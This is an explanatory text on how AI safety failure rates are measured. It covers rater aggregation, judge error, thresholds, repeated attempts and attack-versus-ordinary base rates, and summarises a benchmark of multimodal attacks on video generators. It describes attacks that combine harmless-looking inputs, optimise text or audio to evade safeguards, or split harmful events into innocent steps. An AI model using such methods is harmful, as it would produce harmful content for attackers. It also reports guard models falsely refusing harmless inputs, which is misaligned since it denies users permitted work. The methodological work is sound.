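The argument for the worst-group rule is that an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If the image mocks group B, its members probably understand the insult better than anyone else. But the rule also gives every group a veto, including one that objects to any picture of a gay couple. It is also sensitive to chance. If 30 groups of 20 people all had a true rate of 30%, the highest observed rate would typically be about 50%. DIVE has only about one rating per group for each image, which is too few to apply the rule to individual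 images.

How to combine people's judgements depends on the kind of harm. Pooling is reasonable for gore, where the question is mostly how much a general audience will tolerate. When an image demeans a particular group, that group's judgement should count for more. In either case, the developer should publish both the 20% and the 70%, because nobody can work them out from the pooled 30%.

### Attacks that combine text, sound and pictures

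Raters can judge only what a test shows them, however well they are chosen. Suppose the tutoring company adds an animated face to its app, and the face rolls its eyes while the voice warmly says, "You did really well today." The voice would pass a listening test and the face would pass an image test, but the combination would come across as mocking the child.

In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested generators that produce video with sound, using 11,024 requests, all meant to produce harmful clips. The requests cover violence and gore, sexual content, illegal activities, hate, and politically sensitive content. Each request combines two or more types of input (text, image, audio and video), and the set covers all 11 possible combinations.

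The harmful aim is explicit in some requests and disguised in others. Other requests use text or audio optimised to get past safeguards, or split a harmful event into innocent-looking steps. In 2,350 requests every input is harmful by itself, and in 7,224 only some are. The remaining 1,450, which Jiang and colleagues call "Composed Harm", combine inputs that are each harmless alone.

Three AI safety experts watched all 32,592 resulting clips and decided by majority vote whether each was harmful. A clip counted as harmful only if it showed the essential harm the request was meant to produce, so a clip with unrelated violence could count as safe. Three AI models also judged the clips.

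| Generator | Requests tested | Requests that produced a harmful clip | Harmful share of clips, experts | Harmful share of clips, AI majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 11,024 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 54.7% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 5,024 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 54.4% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 9,324 | 73.2% | 73.2% | 46.4% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 11,024 | 34.0% | 51.9% | 40.1% |

The first three are open models. Seedance 2.0 is a commercial service whose own safeguards blocked 3,804 of the requests. The team tested daVinci-MagiHuman on only four of the 11 input combinations and MiniMax-H3 on ten. Small differences between them therefore mean little.

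Harmless-looking inputs often produced harmful clips. With two such inputs, the rates were 85.7% for LTX-2, 67.0% for daVinci-MagiHuman, 61.9% for MiniMax-H3 and 24.3% for Seedance 2.0. With four inputs, Seedance's rate reached 74.0%, though that test used only 50 requests.

The experts gave each clip one verdict for sound and picture together, so their verdicts do not show how often harm arises only from the combination. "Composed Harm" does not show this either, because it describes the inputs, and two harmless inputs can lead to a video that is plainly violent with the sound off. Harm from the combination does seem to occur, since people who checked the AI judges' work found that the judges had missed some harm conveyed jointly by audio and video. To measure how often it occurs, the developer would need different raters to judge the sound alone, the picture alone and the whole clip. The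 developer could then count the clips that pass the first two tests and fail the third.

### What goes into a failure rate

Seedance's 34.0% averages very different results. The rate was 5.5% with image, audio and video inputs, and 65.9% with text, audio and video. A different mix of requests would have changed the overall rate, even with the same generator.

Prompts may also fail to test what researchers say they test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts for language models. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were meant to make a model violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, but complying would clearly break those rules in only one case. A model may have a high failure rate on such prompts only because it answers reasonable questions.

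The judge changes the rate too. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful outputs, $t$ the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and $f$ the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is, on average,

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

If a judge flags a fraction $t$ of harmful clips and a fraction $f$ of the others, and these rates are the same for two generators, the gap it measures between them is the true gap multiplied by $t - f$. Among generated clips, the experts found a gap of almost 40 points between LTX-2 and Seedance, and the AI majority found a gap of less than 15. A judge that caught 58% of the harmful clips and wrongly flagged 21% of the others would produce this pattern. Some of the flags counted as wrong may have been correct, because the experts counted only the intended harm.

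If a judge's error rates differ between systems, two equally good systems can appear different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A developer therefore needs the judge's false positive and false negative rates for every generator, not just its overall accuracy.

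The next choice is the threshold, meaning how many votes it takes to call an output harmful. It hardly mattered in the video test, because the experts agreed unanimously on 96.3% of the clips. If one vote had been enough, the share of clips judged harmful across all the generators would have risen only from 75.6% to 77.0%. The threshold would matter far more for DIVE's images, where people disagree so much. The experts' agreement shows that trained people can apply a narrow rule consistently, but it doesn't show whether the public would judge the same clips harmful.

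A rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has probability $p$ of producing something harmful, at least one of $k$ independent attempts does so with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing something harmful, a product that offers four pictures at a time will show a harmful one for 3.9% of requests. Over 392 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful result rises to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that used the best of 392 answers from one method but a single answer from another. They also found that asking an older Llama model the same plain questions 50 times each produced at least one harmful answer to 83% of them, close to the 88% reported for the best of 17 specialised attacks.

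The failure rate depends on whether refused requests are counted. Seedance failed on 34.0% of all requests, which is the relevant figure for someone asking how often an attack works. It failed on 51.9% of the clips it generated, so its overall rate is low largely because it refused many requests. Jiang and colleagues sent the generators no harmless requests, so we don't know how often Seedance would refuse those too.

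They did test the separate models that screen requests on harmless inputs. Their own model, PerceptGuard, raised false alarms on 8.5% of 550 such inputs, and a rival, GuardReasoner-Omni, on 24.0%. On 428 harmless text-image pairs that look suspicious in part, the rates were 42.5% and 66.6%.

### From attacks to ordinary use

Like the ChatGPT Images rates, those in *Multi2AV-Safety* come only from prompts designed to cause trouble. If such prompts make up a share $a$ of real requests, the rate in use is

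$$F = a\,F_{\text{attack}} + (1-a)\,F_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

Suppose a generator fails on 34% of attacks and 0.01% of ordinary requests. If one request in 100 is an attack, it fails on about 0.35% of all requests. If one in 10,000 is an attack, it fails on about 0.013%, which is 26 times lower. An attack test measures only the failure rate on attacks, $F_{\text{attack}}$, and only for attacks like those in the test. Real attackers can try again or invent new attacks.

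Failures in ordinary use also need their own test because they may differ in kind from those other tests find. GPT-Live's weak results on emotional reliance with real users' prompts suggest this. Measuring these failures takes large samples. If a developer checks $n$ randomly chosen requests and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one request in 10,000 fails would take about 30,000 requests with no failures.

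### A convincing evaluation

A convincing evaluation of the tutor with an animated face would report results separately for three sets of requests: a random sample from real lessons, deliberate attacks, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It would identify who wrote the attacks and include the rule that defines a failure and the number of attempts each request got. For each set, it would give the number of acceptable, harmful and blocked replies, so readers could calculate whichever rate they needed.

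People would judge the voice alone, the face alone and the two together. If a model did most of the judging, the report would give a comparison of the model's verdicts with people's on a random sample from each version of the tutor, with misses and false alarms listed separately. Some raters would judge the same clips twice, to show how much of the disagreement is error.

The raters would include children's parents and teachers from every country where the company sells the app, with enough people in each group for a useful margin of error. At a true rate of 70%, the margin is about 20 points either way with 20 raters and about five with 320. The company would publish each group's results and explain which rule it used to combine them and why.
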